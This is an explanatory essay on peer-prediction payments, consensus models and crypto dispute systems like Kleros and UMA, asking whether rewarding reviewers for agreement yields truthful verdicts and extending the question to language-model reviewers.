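For two careful reviewers on the panel, who agree on 80.6% of rulings, the formula correctly gives an accuracy of 89%. For two reviewers who pass everything, it gives 100%, but their real accuracy is 90%. That is slightly higher than the careful reviewers' accuracy, even though reviewers who pass everything catch no unfaithful rulings. When unfaithful rulings are rare, overall accuracy is a poor measure of a reviewer, and the payer needs separate hit and false-alarm rates.

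To estimate both kinds of error, Spencer needed more than two verdicts per case. Joseph Gastwirth and Michael Sinclair had worked around this with some of the older data by assuming that judges had the same rate of each kind of error in burglary cases as in car-theft cases, and that juries did too, though the share of guilty defendants could differ between the two crimes. Two types of crime give six independent frequencies, just enough to estimate six unknowns.

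Spencer instead used ratings of the strength of the evidence, which judges and jurors had given in most of the newer cases. He fitted several models that treated the correct verdict as unknown. In his preferred model, 28% of the defendants were not guilty. Juries convicted 25% of the defendants who were not guilty and acquitted 14% of those who were guilty, while judges would have convicted 37% of the first group and acquitted 2% of the second. About 10% of the defendants juries convicted were not guilty, with a standard error of 3 percentage points.

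Other assumptions gave very different results:

| Spencer's assumption | Defendants not guilty | Juries convict if not guilty | Jury accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred model | 28% | 25% | 83% |
| No direct link between guilt and ratings of the evidence | 15% | 6% | 82% |
| Verdicts depend on guilt only through ratings of the evidence | 94% | 69% | 34% |

Spencer rejected the last two models because they fitted the data much worse. But a good fit doesn't show that the preferred model is right, as the three copies demonstrate. The preferred model assumes that the judge's errors are unrelated to the jury's among cases with the same correct verdict and the same ratings of the evidence. Spencer acknowledges that false evidence could mislead both judge and jury, which would make the estimated error rates too low. He says the estimates justify no action except further studies.

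He is also unsure what the hidden verdict represents. He wanted it to represent whether the defendant was actually guilty, but if judge and jury both acquit because the evidence is weak, the model may classify a guilty defendant as not guilty. He suggests checking a sample of cases against transcripts and interviews. The payer faces the same uncertainty about constitutional rulings. If reviewers tend to flag rulings that depart from precedent, the model's "unfaithful" category may contain the unconventional rulings, even those that follow the founding text.

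Spencer recommends that researchers routinely collect agreement rates. In a footnote, he warns against using such statistics to regulate, reward or punish anyone, because this may well corrupt them, as with counts of enemy bodies in wartime.

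## Do these payments reward truth or only coordination?

Peer prediction rewards people on agreement statistics, which Spencer warned about. Critics often object that such payments reward coordination and not truth. This objection treats three different problems as one: reviewers may agree without looking at the rulings, they may agree on something that is easier to see than faithfulness, or they may read carefully, report honestly and all be wrong.

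Dasgupta and Ghosh's comparison across rulings largely solves the problem of empty agreement, since reviewers who pass everything without reading it average zero points, while careful reviewers average 0.088. It helps much less with the other two problems.

### Agreeing on something easy to see

Suppose 17% of rulings don't quote the founding text, and whether a ruling quotes it has nothing to do with whether the ruling is faithful. A feature like this, which a reviewer can check in seconds, is a low-effort signal.

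If every reviewer flags exactly the rulings without a quotation, two reviewers always match on the same ruling. On different rulings, they match 71.8% of the time, just as careful reviewers do. Their average score is therefore

1 − 0.718 = 0.282,

more than three times what careful reviewers earn. At $57 per point, they each collect about $16 per ruling for a glance, while careful reviewers only just recover their $5 of reading time.

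A reviewer who reads carefully while the others look for quotations earns zero on average, because her flags are unrelated to theirs. No information in the ruling could earn her more than 0.282, because she can already see at a glance exactly what her peer will report.

Other multi-task payments have the same weakness. Under Kong and Schoenebeck's mutual-information payment, the quotation-checkers earn 0.456 and careful reviewers earn 0.040. Under the determinant payment, the quotation-checkers earn about ten times as much as careful reviewers. The data-processing inequality guarantees that a reviewer can't gain by distorting the information she has, but it doesn't give her a reason to collect the information the payer wants.

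Careful reading is also an equilibrium in this example, because a reviewer's score drops to zero if she alone switches to checking quotations. The equilibrium is more fragile if a missing quotation is a rough sign that a ruling is unfaithful. Suppose half of the unfaithful rulings lack a quotation, compared with 13% of the faithful ones. A reviewer who only checks quotations while her peers read carefully then scores 0.046. At $57 per point, she makes $2.63 per ruling for almost no work, while a careful reviewer has 3 cents left after paying for her time. Each reviewer therefore has a reason to start skimming even if nobody proposes it.

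The payer can remove that temptation by offering about $120 per point. But each member of a panel that has already settled on quotations would then earn $34 per ruling, while a careful reviewer would earn less than $6 after the cost of reading.

*Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) gives an example in which the easy answer is wrong. Asked which US state is closest to Africa, most people guess Florida. The answer is Maine, but someone who knows this also knows that most others will say Florida, so a payment for agreement gives her a reason to say Florida too. The paper credits Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown with showing how badly low-effort signals damage peer prediction.

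### Honest reports of a shared mistake

Now suppose nobody skims. One article of the founding text requires the approval of "two-thirds of the members". This means all members, but every reviewer has learned from the same commentary that it means the members present. Of every 1,000 rulings, 900 are faithful, and 50 of those apply the article correctly. These 50 look unfaithful to the reviewers, who flag 80% of them.

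The reviewers' average score rises from 0.088 to 0.125, because the mistake gives them more to agree about. If one reviewer notices the mistake and passes those 50 rulings whenever she finds nothing else wrong, her average falls to 0.083. She would earn more by flagging them too, because she knows that her peers flag such rulings 80% of the time and other rulings far less often. Honest reporting therefore pays best only for the reviewers who share the mistake. A Dawid-Skene model wouldn't help her either, since it would treat the 50 rulings as unfaithful.

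Waggoner and Chen define a truthful report as the correct one given what the respondent believes. In their model, a payment can depend on the reports and on who knows what, but not on the true state of the world. The mutual-information payment likewise measures how much one report reveals about another, and its formula does not include the right answer. The theorems correctly establish that, under their assumptions, a reviewer does best to report her signal. They don't address whether her signal is accurate, which depends on her training and on how she reads.

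A report can therefore be "honest" even if the reviewer did not examine the ruling carefully. A reviewer who looks only for a quotation, and flags the ruling because it has none, is accurately reporting the only signal she collected.

### What forecasts can add

The Bayesian truth serum can favour an answer that most people reject, so it is the obvious reply to the charge that these methods only reward agreement. It also copes better with signals that take little effort to observe. If all reviewers flag the rulings that lack quotations, they can forecast one another's answers perfectly, so they score zero, just as they would by passing everything. With the forecast weight set at one half, an honest panel scores above zero, before subtracting the effort of reading. But if only one reviewer reads carefully, she still gains nothing, because she could already predict her colleagues' answers without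 reading.

Forecasts can sometimes also expose a common mistake, as long as not everyone makes it. Suppose 80% of reviewers accept the commentary and flag a ruling that counts all members, and they expect 95% of the panel to flag it. The other 20% know the correct reading and how popular the wrong one is, so they forecast 80%. The average forecast is that 92% will flag the ruling, but only 80% do. Passing it is therefore more common than forecast, which makes it the "surprisingly popular" verdict, and it is correct.

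Prelec and colleagues tested this logic in simulations where voters knew how opinion would divide under each possible answer. Individual voters were right 75% of the time and majorities 86% of the time, while the surprisingly popular answer was almost always right in large groups.

But suppose the commentary is correct and the 20% belong to a school with an eccentric theory of voting rules. They know they are outnumbered, and their colleagues have never heard of the theory. The votes and forecasts could be the same as before, and the rule would then pick their wrong answer. Prelec and colleagues' proof excludes this case by assuming that everyone reasons correctly from shared starting beliefs, so that holding a minority view is itself evidence. But schools of legal interpretation often disagree about the starting beliefs.

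### Paying for what a skimmer would miss

Kong and Schoenebeck's 2018 paper directly addresses the problem of people coordinating on a signal that takes little effort to observe. Its key assumption is that people who work harder or know more can tell what people who work less or know less would say. For example, someone who has read an essay closely can guess the grade it would get from a reader who looked only at the grammar. The payer can therefore ask for both judgments and pay mainly for the information that the careful one adds.

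On the panel, their method for multiple tasks would work roughly like this:

1. Each reviewer gives her own verdict on every ruling, and also the verdict she thinks a skimmer would give.
2. The payer picks a ruling and groups it with all the others on which a peer reported the same skimmer's verdict.
3. He applies Dasgupta and Ghosh's comparison within that group only, and pays separately, at a much lower rate, for agreement on the skimmer's verdicts.

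Rulings without quotations are now compared only with one another. Reviewers who flag every one of them agree as often on different rulings as on the same one, so they score zero for their own verdicts. Careful reviewers still score 0.088 if quotations are unrelated to faithfulness, and 0.081 if quotations are a rough guide to it, as in the earlier example.

Kong and Schoenebeck illustrate the general version with ten people who grade an essay. Each can check its length, writing or quality, and anyone who judges the quality also learns the other two. Good writing and good quality go together in 80% of essays. Graders always get the length right, but they perceive the writing correctly 90% of the time and the quality only 70% of the time. The mutual information between a grader's signals and a peer's is 0.919 if the grader checks only length and writing, and 0.931 if the grader also judges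 quality. An ordinary mutual-information payment would therefore give a grader who doesn't judge quality almost 99% of the pay of one who does.

Their payment adds up a separate amount for each level:

Σₘ αₘ × I(her signals; a peer's signal at level m, given the peer's signals at lower levels).

The payer chooses the weight αₘ for each level. Once length and writing are known, the information remaining at the quality level is 0.0115 for a careful grader and 0.0041 for a skimmer. Both figures are tiny, but the first is 2.8 times the second, and the payer can magnify the difference by raising the weight on quality. In the example, two graders need 5 units of effort to judge quality and the other eight need 10. The cheapest contract weights quality about 760 times as heavily as writing. It pays the two efficient graders just enough to cover their effort, and the other eight do nothing.

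The method needs at least two people who find the most demanding work worthwhile, because each must have a peer to be compared with. If only one person on the panel reads carefully, that person's verdict has nothing to match, so a panel can still get stuck on skimming. Coordinating on skimming used to pay well, but under this method it pays almost nothing, which reduces it to the less tempting problem of empty agreement.

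The payer must also know which low-effort signals to allow for. Kong and Schoenebeck concede that their key assumption fails if people collude on something irrelevant, such as the third letter of the third word. A careful reviewer wouldn't think to report that letter as a skimmer's verdict, and colluders who used it to flag 17% of rulings would again score 0.282. A second version of the method learns the levels from the reports, but its analysis assumes an unlimited number of tasks.

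For the panel, the payer could collect the skimmers' verdicts by giving some reviewers only 15 seconds per ruling, similar to a suggestion in the paper. That would probably deal with quotations, length and which side won. It wouldn't help with the commentary, because nobody who believes it regards it as a shortcut. It also wouldn't help with rival schools of interpretation, because neither side knows everything the other knows. Kong and Schoenebeck had not tested the method on people and called this a key next step.

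### Would reviewers really coordinate?

Strangers who can't communicate may struggle to settle on the same low-effort signal. A ruling has many visible features, and two reviewers who choose unrelated ones score zero. If each reviewer picked at random from ten equally obvious features, they would average only 0.028 points. At $100 per point, low-effort signals beat careful reading only if two reviewers have at least a 14% chance of picking the same one.

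That gives some protection, but not much on a standing panel. A few features of a case are obvious, such as who won, and reviewers who see their scores can learn which ones to base their reports on to earn more. Players in Gao and colleagues' Halloween game learned to coordinate in much the same way.

People may also prefer to be honest. Most players who were paid a flat fee in that experiment were honest, and Lehmann points to a wider literature on preferences for truth-telling. This preference should make reviewers reluctant to lie about a fault they have found. It protects less against skimming, because a reviewer who skims and reports her first impression isn't lying.

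Better evidence comes from forecasting, where paying people to match others has sometimes improved accuracy. Lehmann describes an experiment in which Karger and colleagues told some of their 1,284 participants that they would earn the most by predicting the answers of people with a record of accurate forecasts, known as "superforecasters". These participants were more accurate than people who had no such incentive, and not significantly less accurate than people scored against actual outcomes. The truth is the natural thing to coordinate on when you expect others to aim for it and to be good at finding it.

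The superforecasters had a reason to aim at the truth, though, since the researchers scored them against the outcomes. Lehmann also suspects that participants trusted the superforecasters' judgment far more than their own. A reviewer has less reason to expect an accurate report from an equal whom she suspects of skimming.

### What makes a reading of a legal text correct?

The two-thirds vote example depends on the article having a correct meaning that every reviewer can miss, which not everyone would accept. If being faithful to a text means following the reading that competent readers share, their agreement is evidence of faithfulness, and perhaps the only evidence there can be.

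Anthropologists have a statistical theory built on a similar idea. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) ask how a researcher who doesn't know a culture can work out its answers to a set of questions and which informants know them best. They treat culture as a pool of information that its members share, and they count the answers in that pool as correct.

Their model gives each informant a competence, D, which is the probability that she knows the answer to a question. If she doesn't know it, she guesses. On true-or-false questions, informants i and j give the same answer with probability

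(1 + DᵢDⱼ) / 2.

The researcher can therefore double two informants' match rate and subtract one to get the product of their competences. Suppose A and B match on 78% of questions, A and C on 71%, and B and C on 74%. The products are 0.56, 0.42 and 0.48, and the only positive competences that fit are 0.7 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.6 for C. With more informants, the researcher looks for the competences that best fit all the match rates, then weights each informant's answers by competence to estimate the answer key.

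The calculation resembles the Dawid-Skene model but uses one number per person instead of a table of error rates. Both assume conditional independence, but this calculation also assumes that all informants share one answer key and that all questions are equally difficult.

Romney and colleagues first tested the model by asking 41 students 40 general-knowledge questions. The competences they estimated from matches between students' answers alone had a correlation of 0.93 with those they calculated from the students' real scores. The model recovered every answer except the name of the star of the film *Spartacus*, because most students wrongly believed it was Burton.

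They then applied it to beliefs about illness in a Guatemalan town, where 24 people had said which of 27 diseases were contagious. One shared factor explained 69% of the variation and the next only 8%, the pattern the model predicts when people share an answer key. Average competence was 0.82. The model classified every disease with more than 99.99% confidence, including polio, which 17 of the 24 informants wrongly said was not contagious.

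Polio is contagious, so the answer is medically wrong, though it may well describe correctly what people in the town believed. Both judgments are about the same 24 answers. A later guide, *Cultural consensus theory*, describes the method as estimating "culturally appropriate or correct answers", but for polio the culturally appropriate answer is not the correct one.

The model can also indicate that informants share no common answer key. When Romney and colleagues asked whether each disease needed a hot or a cold remedy, the two largest factors were almost the same size and many informants had negative scores on the first. They concluded that the informants had no coherent shared beliefs about this. A payer could run the same check before treating a panel's consensus as the meaning of the founding text, since a panel divided into schools of interpretation should fail it.

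The consensus view has much in its favour as an account of law. Words get their meaning from the people who use them, and it is hard to see what could make "a fair hearing" require something that no competent lawyer has ever taken it to require. On this view, the panel's shared reading of "two-thirds of the members" may be what the article now means, and the problem of a shared mistake largely disappears.

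The opposing view fits other things that lawyers say and do. A court that overrules a precedent often declares that the earlier decision was wrong when it was made, even if everyone accepted it at the time. Someone who found that the drafters had rejected the words "members present" would have a good argument against the commentary even before anyone agreed with her. A founding text is also supposed to restrain those who apply it, which it can hardly do if it means whatever they jointly take it to mean.

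Neither view justifies rewarding agreement on signals that take little effort to observe. If reviewers all flag the rulings that contain no quotations, their answers always match, and Romney and colleagues' formula would give each of them a perfect competence of 1. But they agree because they all skim, and even someone who equates faithfulness with consensus wants the consensus of people who have read the ruling.

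### Two worlds with the same reports

If a reading can be wrong even when everyone accepts it, no calculation from the reports alone can reveal the error. In the original panel, for example, 100 of every 1,000 rulings might contradict the commentary on the two-thirds rule, and reviewers might flag 80% of those and 10% of the other 900.

In one world the commentary is right, so the 100 rulings are unfaithful. In the other it is wrong, so those 100 rulings are faithful, and 50 of the other rulings are unfaithful because they follow the commentary. Reviewers have read the same books in both worlds, so they reach the same conclusions.

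| | Commentary right | Commentary wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rulings that a reviewer flags | 17% | 17% |
| Average multi-task score | 0.088 | 0.088 |
| Unfaithful rulings per 1,000 | 100 | 50 |
| Share of them that a reviewer flags | 80% | 10% |
| Chance that a flagged ruling is unfaithful | 47% | 3% |

The payer sees only the first two rows. Any payment rule or statistical model based only on the reports must give the same output in both worlds, so any conclusion drawn from that output about the 100 rulings is wrong in one of the two worlds. More reviewers or more rulings would only make his estimate of the same 17% more precise.

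Asking different questions can sometimes help. Forecasts could distinguish Prelec and colleagues' two questions, which had identical votes, because respondents knew how the votes would divide in each world. Here no reviewer has any evidence that the commentary might be wrong, so their forecasts, rankings and confidence levels would also be the same whether it is right or wrong. Prelec and colleagues accept this limit and suggest asking what is more likely "given current evidence". The panel could then answer that question correctly even if it is wrong about the article.

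To tell the worlds apart, the payer needs evidence that differs between them, such as the drafting records or the report of a reader who didn't learn from the commentary. Someone who thinks competent readers can't all be wrong needs outside evidence too, because ten reviewers who trained on one commentary are only some of the competent readers. Their reports would look the same whether lawyers elsewhere shared their reading or had never heard of it.

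## What happened when strangers were paid to agree on what a rule means?

Two online systems pay strangers to settle disputes, many about wording, by rewarding those who vote with the majority, which is a form of output agreement. Kleros is a private court for online contracts. UMA settles disputed bets on Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts on future events.

Their designers rely on an idea from the game theorist Thomas Schelling. Suppose you must meet a stranger in New York tomorrow and can't communicate beforehand. Any time and place will do if you both choose it, so you look for one that stands out. Schelling called such a solution a focal point. *Kleros* (Lesaege, George and Ast, 2021), which sets out the design of the Kleros system, reports that the most common answer is noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal.

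Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the Ethereum blockchain, turned this into a payment rule called SchellingCoin. Owners of a digital coin vote by secret ballot on a question such as whether it rained in Paris this morning. Voters in the majority gain 10% of their coins, and the rest lose 10%. Each voter should tell the truth because she expects the others to, and they expect the same of her. The truth is an obvious focal point when the question is about the weather, but it may not be when the question is what a contract means.

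### How Kleros pays its jurors

The parties to a contract name Kleros as their arbitrator in advance. In Lesaege and colleagues' example, Alice in France hires Bob in Guatemala to build a website and then complains about its quality. The dispute goes through these steps:

1. People who want to be jurors deposit ("stake") Kleros's digital token in a court that suits their skills, such as one for website quality.
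2. Kleros draws jurors at random, three in this example. Someone who stakes more tokens has a better chance of selection, and the draw can pick her twice, which gives her two votes.
3. The jurors read the evidence and the court's written policies, then vote. In most designs the votes stay hidden until voting ends, so that jurors can't copy each other.
4. The option with the most votes wins. Jurors who chose another option lose a fixed deposit. The winners divide those deposits and the jurors' fees equally.
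5. A dissatisfied party can appeal to a jury of twice the size plus one, so three jurors become seven and then 15. Each appeal costs more. Kleros pays the jurors in every round according to the final verdict.

Because of the last step, a juror should try to predict the final jury's verdict, which may differ from her own jury's. Suppose seven jurors each risk a $20 deposit for a $10 fee. Six vote for Bob, but a later jury finds for Alice. The one juror who voted for Alice collects all $70 in fees and the other six jurors' $120 in deposits. Lesaege and colleagues call this the "lone voice of reason" effect. It rewards a juror for spotting a mistake only if a larger jury will correct it.

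Lesaege and colleagues also show that a suitable fee and deposit can make careful voting an equilibrium. They assume that a juror who doesn't read the case is no more likely to pick the winning answer than one who does. That assumption fails on the panel. Two careful reviewers both flag a ruling only 7.3% of the time, so a third who passes everything unread is in the majority 92.7% of the time, compared with 90.3% for a careful third reviewer. With a $10 fee and a $20 deposit, the reviewer who never reads averages $10.72 per ruling, while the careful one averages $10 before subtracting $5 for her time. A larger deposit widens the gap.

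But Kleros jurors see only cases that somebody has paid to dispute, which are probably more evenly balanced. If half of the disputed rulings were unfaithful, a reviewer who passed everything would average $4, while a careful one would still average $10, or $5 after the cost of reading. Paying for agreement therefore makes more sense for contested rulings than for all rulings.

### How UMA settles a disputed bet

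Most Polymarket contracts never reach a vote. Someone proposes an outcome, and it stands unless another user challenges it before a deadline, as Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* explains. After a second challenge, holders of UMA's digital token vote in secret, with one vote per token, and those in the minority pay a penalty. UMA does not pick voters at random, so anyone with enough tokens can influence any dispute they choose.

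Polymarket's staff used to resolve disputes. The company began handing the job to UMA in early 2022, when it reached a settlement with an American financial regulator, according to *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, Mint's reprint of a May 2026 *Wall Street Journal* investigation. Polymarket says only 0.2% of its contracts lead to a vote.

### Was it a suit?

In 2025, Polymarket traders bet on the question "Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?" The Ukrainian president had made a point of wearing military clothing, even at formal events. On June 24 he arrived at a NATO summit in a black blazer, a collared shirt and suit trousers, without a tie. Most outlets covering the event said he wore a suit, according to DL News' *Polymarket bettors clash over $14m Zelenskyy suit dispute*.

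One member of the UMA community told other users that the contract depended on whether the media believed Zelenskyy's outfit was a suit, not whether the voters did. A trader quoted in The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* likewise argued that the coverage was more than enough for a "credible reporting consensus". On that reading, there was a strong case for resolving the market to "yes".

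Traders on the other side pointed to the cut of the jacket and the missing tie. They also had a precedent, since UMA had decided that a similar outfit Zelenskyy wore in May wasn't a suit. *Wired* asked a menswear expert, who said the June outfit met the technical definition of a suit but that most people wouldn't think of it as one.

The token holders voted on the question three times. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* gives the results:

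| Dispute | Leading answer | Its share | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 25 | No suit yet | 92.74% | 7.26% |
| June 30 | No suit yet | 93.76% | 6.00% |
| July 4 | No suit | 93.25% | 5.44% |

The market resolved to "no" on July 8. The Defiant reports that it had first resolved to "yes", but none of the three votes had that result, so the "yes" was probably a proposed outcome that traders challenged.

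Total trading reached $242 million, more than 57% of it in the last six days, after the market should have closed. That total counts every trade, so the sum that depended on the result was smaller. Shares that would pay a dollar if the answer was "yes" never sold for more than 20 cents in the final days. What Zelenskyy had worn in June could no longer change, so people were now betting on how the token holders would vote.

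A token holder who thought the press had settled the matter still had a reason to vote "no". By the second vote, she knew that 93% of the first vote had gone against "yes", so she could expect a penalty for voting "yes". The later votes therefore add little evidence about what the contract meant. Even in the first vote, the May ruling gave everyone an obvious answer to coordinate on.

Precedent can be a good reason for a decision. Courts follow it to treat like cases alike, and traders who had relied on the May ruling could fairly have complained if UMA had ignored it. But a ruling about similar clothes in May isn't evidence of what journalists wrote in June. If the contract depended on press reports, as the "yes" side claimed, voters needed to look at those reports. UMA, however, paid them to apply whichever test they expected other voters to apply.

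### Voters with money on the answer

Angry traders said large token holders had rigged the result. The Defiant found that the ten largest voters held about 6.5 million tokens, roughly 30% of those used in an average vote, and that all UMA tokens together were worth only $95 million. But it reported no proof of manipulation.

UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, said he had seen no evidence of collusion. He argued that token holders want their tokens to gain value and that manipulation would make them worthless. That gives them a reason to avoid scandals, though a voter with a large enough bet could still gain more from a wrong result than she lost on her tokens.

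The ten largest voters probably didn't decide the suit vote by themselves. If they cast 30% of the July votes, all for "no", switching sides would still have left "no" the winner with about 63%. This doesn't rule out that a larger group decided the vote, or that smaller holders copied the ten.

Critics have better evidence from an earlier case. In March 2025, a single actor used 25% of the voting power in a dispute over a $7 million contract on a mineral deal between Ukraine and the United States. The contract resolved to "yes" although the two countries had not officially agreed to a deal. The Defiant calls that result incorrect, and Polymarket promised to build systems to prevent a repeat.

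The *Wall Street Journal* investigation established that conflicts of interest are common. Looking at the previous year, its reporters linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five, at least one voter had money on the outcome, which UMA doesn't forbid. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the votes. Voters therefore had the opportunity and a motive to cheat, but the figures don't measure how often they did. A spokesman for the foundation that oversees UMA said it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation, and blamed the complaints on a few traders who had lost money.

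One voter, known as Scout, admitted that he routinely bet on disputes while voting on them. He argued that people with no money at stake spend five minutes at most on research, while people like him have a reason to get the answer right. A group that pools UMA votes had removed him from its voting committee over allegations of market manipulation, which he denied.

Scout has a point about effort, which flat fees and small penalties do little to encourage. But a trader gains from research only if it helps him win his bet. If he has bet $50,000 on "no" and finds that the answer is "yes", he could lose that money if the vote is correct, so he has a reason to vote "no". The payments in earlier sections all rest on the assumption that a reviewer cares about her fee and not about the outcome.

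A bribe creates the same problem for a voter who hasn't bet. Kleros's main defence is the appeal, because someone who bribes a jury of three may next face seven jurors whom he can't identify in advance. Kleros also tells its appeal jurors to look for signs of bribery, including a "p + epsilon" attack, in which the briber promises slightly more than the majority's reward to anyone who votes his way and ends up in the minority. Voting his way then pays better whatever the others do. If everyone accepts, nobody is in the minority and the briber pays nothing.

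In August 2025, UMA began allowing only approved users to propose outcomes, as reported in The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025). The list of approved users had 37 addresses, according to Catenaa's *UMA to Limit Polymarket Resolution Proposals to Whitelisted Users to Reduce Disputes* (2025). The restriction should prevent some careless proposals, but it doesn't change who votes on a dispute or how much each vote counts.

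Polymarket's founder said in March 2026 that more improvements were coming. The Paypers, a trade publication, reports that a planned Polymarket token could replace UMA's votes. But UMA doesn't seem about to disappear, because an audit by the security firm OpenZeppelin describes new software that connects it to the second version of Polymarket's contracts.

Disputes have become more frequent. When the *Journal* investigated in May 2026, there had already been more than 1,150 that year, more than in all of 2025. A large dispute later arose over whether the company Strategy had sold any bitcoin by May 31. It had, but it announced the sale on June 1, and Polymarket said that nothing had confirmed the sale before the deadline. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes another dispute, over whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent"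 peace.

### Is predicting a majority the same as judging?

In June 2026, the Oxford lawyers Horst Eidenmüller and Hochgürtel argued in *Guessing Is Not Judging* that decisions by Kleros and UMA should not count as arbitral awards. The label matters because courts in more than 170 jurisdictions can enforce such awards under the New York Convention of 1958. Kleros claims its process fits the legal framework for arbitration.

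Their first objection is that hard cases often have no focal point. If the right answer were obvious, the parties would usually settle to avoid the cost of a dispute. Voters can't rely on fairness either, because the parties often disagree about what is fair.

Eidenmüller and Hochgürtel also warn of "phony focal points". If voters expect most of their colleagues to share a prejudice or misread a contract, each has a reason to vote the same way, and the result can be stable but wrong. Tan had made a similar objection in *Kleros: Gaming in Justice* in 2022. Students often tell each other to choose C when they can't answer a multiple-choice question. This does little harm in an exam, but jurors who all adopted such a rule would earn rewards for following it.

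Lesaege and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They accept that many questions have no answer obvious to everyone, but point to Schelling's informal experiments, in which people still chose some options more often than others. They say honest jurors will sometimes lose money, but the system works as long as those jurors gain more than they lose overall. This explains why jurors might keep taking part, but it doesn't show that the popular option is correct. Eidenmüller and Hochgürtel also say that Kleros merely asserts that popular options will emerge.

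Replying to Tan on behalf of the Kleros team, Sharma says the court's written policies give jurors a shared standard to apply. He also argues that a diverse pool of jurors makes irrational rules less likely to take hold, and that appeals make collusion risky. The policies seem the most useful of these defences, because they can direct jurors to the right question. But the suit contract also had a standard, at least according to the "yes" side, and the traders still disagreed about whether the voters had followed it.

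Eidenmüller and Hochgürtel's deeper objection is that a Kleros juror asks which answer will win, rather than which has the best justification, as an arbitrator would. This objection would apply even if the majority were always right. Arbitrators also exchange arguments and give reasons that others can criticise.

The contrast is less sharp in practice, because Sharma says that Kleros jurors can publish their analyses and debate cases in chat groups, and UMA's token holders argue on Discord before they vote. But it is hard to tell in either system whether the reasons people give are genuine. Lesaege and colleagues concede that software can't reliably distinguish a meaningful justification from a random string of text, and they propose a separate court to punish jurors who break rules about justifications.

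If the payer only wants to know which rulings are unfaithful, he may not care whether his reviewers were judging or guessing, as long as they are accurate. But he still needs their reasons to check that they answered the right question. In the suit dispute, we can't tell from the vote totals whether the 93% applied the press test and found that it wasn't met, or ignored it and judged the photographs.

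Sharma challenges critics to produce evidence that Kleros reaches unjust results, pointing out that it had resolved 1,365 disputes with 779 jurors by late 2022. Those numbers show that people use the system, but measuring how often it is right would require comparing its verdicts with answers reached independently. Tan suggests having two groups judge the same case, with a misleading focal point in only one group's version. Sharma agrees that an experiment comparing Kleros-style juries with ordinary ones would be worthwhile.

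### Which payments lead to correct verdicts?

*Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors* (Caragiannis and Schwartzbach, 2022) partly answers this question with a mathematical model. In the model, each dispute has a correct answer that nobody ever observes, and the jurors don't care who wins. Each juror has one vote, the majority decides, and a juror's pay depends only on the share of jurors who voted as she did.

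A juror who makes no effort has a 50% chance of forming the right opinion. In the main example, effort λ changes this chance to

1 − e^(−λ)/2 for a well-informed juror, and e^(−λ)/2 for a misinformed one.

The more a misinformed juror studies the case, the more her background knowledge misleads her. Jurors don't know whether they are misinformed, but they can compare their own opinions with past verdicts. A juror who usually disagrees with them will earn more by voting against her own opinion.

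Let Q be the extra amount a juror expects to earn by voting for the correct answer rather than the wrong one, measured in the same units as her effort λ. She works until the expected gain from a little more effort equals that extra effort, which happens when e^(−λ) = 2/Q. She makes no effort unless Q is above 2 (or below −2, if the wrong answer pays better). When Q is above 2, her vote is correct with probability 1 − 1/Q, which is 67% when Q is 3 and 90% when Q is 10. This also holds for a misinformed juror, who votes against her opinion. With 100 jurors who are each right 67% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right.

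But Caragiannis and Schwartzbach prove that two familiar problems remain whatever the payment. Making no effort is also an equilibrium, and every equilibrium that usually produces correct verdicts has a counterpart in which all the jurors reverse their votes.

Caragiannis and Schwartzbach simulated juries of 100 to find out which equilibrium jurors would reach. All the jurors began by making some effort and voting honestly, then spent 50 rounds adjusting their strategies to the previous round's votes. One payment scheme gave everyone in the majority a fixed reward. Another, similar to Kleros's, divided a reward among the majority and a loss among the minority.

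Under both payments, small rewards led to mostly random verdicts. Once the reward passed a threshold (about 2.5 for the fixed reward), juries with enough well-informed members almost always found the correct answer, and juries with too few almost always chose the wrong one. But when jurors began with very little effort, the verdicts were mostly random even if the reward was above the threshold.

Caragiannis and Schwartzbach also show how to calculate the smallest payment that makes a chosen share of correct votes an equilibrium, if the payer knows how effort affects accuracy. But jurors may not stay at that equilibrium. When the target was 75% and about half the jurors were well-informed, the simulated jurors drifted back to making almost no effort. A revised calculation that treated the target as a minimum gave good results for every target when more than 75% of the jurors were well-informed.

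Larger rewards therefore make a jury more accurate only if what its members know favours the correct verdict. If most of the panel had learned the two-thirds rule from a mistaken commentary, they would count as misinformed on that article, and paying them more would make the jury reach the wrong verdict more consistently.

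## Do these methods work when the judges are language models?

Caragiannis and Schwartzbach's simulated jurors changed their behaviour to earn more. A language model has no use for a fee, but a developer can use the amount it would have earned as a reward in training, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. Whoever collects the answers can also use that amount as a score to rank models or choose between their answers.

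An AI reviewer can also write a page explaining what is wrong with a ruling, rather than just "flag" or "pass". Two reviewers will almost never write the same page, and the earlier payments are based on how often short reports match, so they can't be used to score these explanations.

### Scoring a page of text

Grant Schoenebeck and Fang-Yi Yu designed a payment with three roles. The source gives the answer the payer wants to score, the target answers the same question, and the expert forecasts the target's answer. Qiu, Carroll and Allen adapted this payment to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026). A language model makes a convenient expert because it gives a probability for each successive piece of a text, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole text.

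On a panel of AI reviewers, the method would work like this:

1. The payer takes two reviewers' written opinions on the same ruling, and makes one the source and the other the target.
2. The expert model reads the ruling and calculates the log-probability of the target's exact opinion.
3. It reads the source's opinion as well and calculates the log-probability again.
4. The source scores the increase, log P(target's opinion | source's opinion) − log P(target's opinion).
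5. The payer repeats this for every pair of reviewers, in both roles, and averages each reviewer's scores as a source.

Suppose the target has noticed that a ruling overlooks an exception in article 12. A source makes the target's opinion much easier to forecast by pointing out the same exception, but not by writing only that the ruling seems sound.

If the reviewers could only flag or pass, a source would score ln(0.43/0.17), or +0.93, when it flagged and the target then flagged too. It would score +0.06 if both passed and −0.37 if they disagreed. Honest reviewers would average 0.040, the mutual information calculated earlier. The payer no longer needs a long record of rulings to estimate the probabilities, because the expert supplies them.

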